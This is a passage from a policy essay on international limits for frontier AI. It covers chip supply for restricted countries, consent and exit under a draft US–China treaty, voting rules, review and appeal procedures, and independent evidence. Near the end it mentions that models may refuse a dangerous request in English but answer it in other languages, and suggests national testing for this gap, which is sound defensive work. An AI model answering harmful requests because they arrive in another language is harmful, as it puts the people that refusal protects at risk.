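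The right to buy could also prove useless if chipmakers sold their scarce output to higher bidders, so the agreement should reserve delivery dates as well as quantities. Chinese companies might set up Malaysian-owned fronts, so inspectors would need to check who uses the chips as well as who owns them. Permission to buy elsewhere is worth little while Nvidia dominates the market. If deliveries stopped, Malaysia would do better to withhold the customs records that Washington wants for its own export controls, while still reporting everything inspectors need to enforce the training ban.

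## Giving restricted countries a say and a date for review

Malaysia could get every term in its package and still object to the treaty, because two other governments set the ceiling and could change it next year. However good the terms were, Malaysia would depend on those two governments to keep them.

Leaving countries out also makes a bad limit more likely, even if everyone acts in good faith. A government that has already trained models at 10²⁶ FLOP loses little from a ceiling set there, and it might not notice a compliance cost that forces a laboratory in Nairobi to close.

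A signature doesn't fully answer the objection. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty binds only states that consent to it, and it is void if that consent was obtained by a threat of force. Many developing countries wanted economic pressure to count too, but got only a separate declaration condemning it. A government that signs because it would otherwise lose its chip supply has therefore legally consented, though hardly freely. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring nearly every other state into the treaty they propose, with sanctions where incentives fail.

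Leaving would be harder still. A departing state would have to give a year's notice, then surrender or disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster of more than 16 H100s. In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by not emigrating, comparing them to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Scher and colleagues have a good reason for the exit rule, since a country that left with its chips could endanger everyone, but members need more say in the agreement if they can't safely leave it.

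The same objection applies to AI development without limits. Opening the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, Secretary-General António Guterres said that an experiment on societies was under way "without a plan, and without consent", according to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026). Nobody asked Malawians whether laboratories abroad could build systems that might endanger them, so leading states can't cite the lack of worldwide consent as a reason to do nothing.

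### When a small group may act first

A dangerous model could appear long before 190 governments agreed on a text. Scher and colleagues therefore keep their council small, so that few parties have to approve a change. Guterres warned in September that "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" voluntary pauses won't solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A joint halt by the United States and China, with inspectors, would avoid much of that criticism.

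Those two countries need nobody's permission to restrict only themselves, but they need a justification for restricting others. Urgency can be one if the limit passes the earlier tests for a security reason, most importantly that it binds the two countries as strictly as everyone else. They must also name a date by which the other countries will share in the decision.

An emergency may justify restricting other countries' AI, but it gives no right to keep the restrictions once it has passed. The draft treaty binds the leading countries too, but it sets no date for reviewing the restrictions, and its council *may* admit other states but never has to. The five-country chip licence also falls short, because it exempts buyers with an American parent company and gives no other country a part in the decision.

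A voluntary group's rules can also start to bind outsiders. In November President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety, and argued that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles. A company from a country that had no part in writing the declaration would then have to accept those principles to sell there.

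### What developing countries asked for in 2026

Delegations from 163 countries attended the July Dialogue in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Guterres later said 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

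The Group of 77 (2026), speaking through Uruguay, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It asked for permanent help in building skills and institutions, voluntary funding, a Dialogue that leads to practical cooperation, and better coordination within the UN. It also wanted respect for "policy space", each country's freedom to choose its own policies. The group endorsed safety and human oversight but didn't ask for any limit on frontier training.

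Civil-society groups were more willing to call for bans. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two networks from developing countries, made five demands in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), which argued that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy". They wanted a public computing facility for researchers in developing countries, and common but differentiated responsibilities in AI cooperation. Lean (2026) reports in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that they also sought a global moratorium on selling or using systems that seriously threaten human rights, such as spyware, social scoring, remote biometric recognition and autonomous weapons.

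Support for the moratorium does not imply support for a treaty that sets a training ceiling. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would not affect most face recognition systems, because they need little compute. The moratorium would also restrict governments in the Global South that spy on their own citizens.

Podar, Baffour and colleagues made a similar case in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, before the Paris summit of February 2025. These young campaigners, mostly from countries such as India, Ghana, Nigeria and Kenya, want AI safety institutes in the Global South and a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons. They fear that companies will take risky work to countries with weak rules, much as rich countries shipped toxic waste to poor ones in the 1980s. They also warn that countries may dismiss an agreement written without them as neo-colonial and not comply with it.

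Developing countries demanded a say most explicitly at the UN in September. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) quotes the Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, who told the Security Council that developing countries can't be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She also objected to their being given standards they had too little part in writing. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the session, said 128 delegations had raised AI that year, up from five delegations four years earlier.

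At a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, participants wanted human control of frontier models and shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, and said this had to be a condition of sale. Latecomers usually fear that a supplier will switch a model off, but Mottley wants her government to have that power too.

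The Global South is unlikely to negotiate as one bloc. Cai and Guan find that most African Union members put development first, while South-East Asian states try to balance competing outside rules, and they expect loose cooperation on particular issues, such as affordable computing power and data in local languages. Some countries also join smaller meetings that exclude the rest. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) lists India, Kenya, Brazil and Egypt, but not Malawi, as countries that France brought into AI discussions among advanced economies.

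Cai and Guan argue that the ability to test models and regulate purchases matters more than seats in AI governance talks. They have a point. Participants at a Global Network Initiative event in Geneva complained that AI forums rarely show how anyone's contribution changed the outcome, and a delegation that can't assess a model will struggle to influence decisions. But even a country with excellent engineers can only advise if it has no vote.

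### Four ways to decide

In the 2025 draft treaty, the United States and China must both agree before their council acts, and either can veto the treaty's technical body. Other treaty members may recommend amendments, which the council is "not obligated to adopt". The council may let countries it chooses join a debate and see sensitive information. In the council's favour, its members pay the treaty's regular budget.

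The council also judges disputes. A country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't settle the matter, it can go to the council. Because the council works by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself, and either could certainly block a surprise inspection of its own data centres. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has a council of 41 states, and an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of them vote to stop it. The United States and China would run their own checks on each other, which partly makes up for this, but Malaysia would have to trust what they chose to report.

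Weighted votes would give more countries a say, but a country's share of the votes may not match its power over decisions. In the earlier example, country A holds 75% of the chips, so it could decide everything alone if votes were weighted by chips. If they were weighted by population, A would have only a tenth of the votes, but any two countries could outvote the third, so A would have the same power as C. A country's power also depends on the size of the majority required. At the International Monetary Fund, the United States has about a sixth of the votes and can block any decision that needs 85%.

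A double majority, as in the ozone fund, requires a majority of leaders and a majority of latecomers to agree. Under universal membership, each state has one vote and a scientific panel supplies the evidence. The 97 least populous UN members would then form a majority, with less than a tenth of the world's population. A more serious problem is that a ceiling adopted over American and Chinese objections would bind almost no one able to exceed it.

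| Rule | Who can tighten or lift the limit | What latecomers can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China council | Both powers together | Recommend changes | The powers judge themselves |
| Votes weighted by chips | Country A alone | Almost nothing | Rewards early buyers |
| Votes weighted by population | Any two of A, B and C | Form a majority with one other country | Favours populous states |
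| Double majority | Most leaders and most latecomers | Block a change together | Slow, with two groups able to block |
| One state, one vote, with a panel | Most states | Outvote the leaders | The leaders may refuse to join |

A treaty could use different rules for different decisions. The draft lets the head of the technical body tighten a limit immediately when delay would be dangerous, and the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The treaty could keep that emergency power but require a double majority for any lasting change. A state under investigation would have no vote on its own inspection. Leading states would dislike losing that veto, but in return other countries would have a reason to trust the inspections.

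### The Secretary-General's one-year deadline

In Barbados, Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He listed shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply the rules. He did not list any limits on training or chips.

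The next day Guterres told the Security Council that the Global Dialogue gives every country a voice and the UN's scientific panel gives them the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But neither body can impose a limit. The Dialogue next meets in New York in May 2027, halfway to the deadline and after Guterres has left office. President Trump has called concern about AI risk a "hoax", so a binding framework by November 2027 looks unlikely. Latecomers could still use the year to secure agreement on rules for evidence and review before anyone negotiates a ceiling, while no government yet knows exactly which limit those rules will apply to.

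### A procedure for review

The draft treaty invites all members to a review conference every three years. But it has no end date and only the council can amend it, so most members could criticise the limit but not change it.

Review needs published criteria for lifting the limit. Scher and colleagues suggest several, including a research field with years of success in making AI systems behave as intended, and an established consensus that its methods work. They add that leaders may want to solve problems such as unemployment first. These are sensible aims but poor criteria, because a government that wanted to keep the limit could always say the consensus wasn't established yet. A better text would name the tests, the people who run them and the results that count as passing. It could also allow partial steps, such as letting a latecomer repeat an old training run under inspection before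 anyone attempts a larger one.

The burden of proof should shift over time. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health lets a state act on insufficient evidence, provided it looks for better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable period. An AI treaty could copy this by letting a plausible danger justify a restriction for the first two years. After that, the restricting side would have to show that the danger persists and that a milder limit wouldn't be enough.

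It shouldn't have to show that disaster is *likely*. A simple test keeps the limit if

p × H > K

where p is the yearly chance that lifting it causes a catastrophe, H is the harm and K is what the limit costs each year. If the harm is $100 trillion and the limit costs $200 billion a year, the limit is worth keeping whenever p is above 0.2%. Nobody can measure p that precisely. But the formula makes each side state its numbers, and latecomers can check whether K includes their own losses.

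An expiry date suits some limits better than others. The five-country chip licence could end after two years unless the US government renewed it with fresh evidence. A ceiling on training runs that might kill millions shouldn't disappear because a conference deadlocked. If members hadn't renewed that arrangement after five years, the ceiling could stay while the leaders lost their privileges, including the exemption for existing models and the two powers' control of the council. The leaders might threaten to quit, so the treaty should state this default clearly from the start.

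A wrongly listed country needs **an appeal**. The Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, gives each one an action plan and sends a team to check progress before removing it. The UN has gone further for people and organisations on its Al-Qaida sanctions list. If an independent ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep it, or one of them takes the case to the Security Council. For a chip control, the steps could be:

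1. On the day of listing, the restricting state tells the country which facts led to it and what would have to change.
2. The country replies, and may invite inspectors.
3. A reviewer with access to the secret evidence reports within 90 days.
4. If the reviewer finds the listing unjustified, it lapses 60 days later unless the restricting state publishes reasons for keeping it.

The last step is weaker than the UN's version because the government that made a listing can renew it alone. But Brazil would at least learn what it had to fix.

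All of this depends on **independent evidence**. The UN panel's 40 experts produced their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). But under the draft treaty, Washington and Beijing receive all of the technical body's information, and that body decides what anyone else may see in detail. The panel should receive the raw test results too, under the same secrecy rules. Latecomers can also supply their own evidence. A panel brief released in November warns that models can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, and recommends that countries run their own tests. Malawi, for example, could test whether a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Chichewa.
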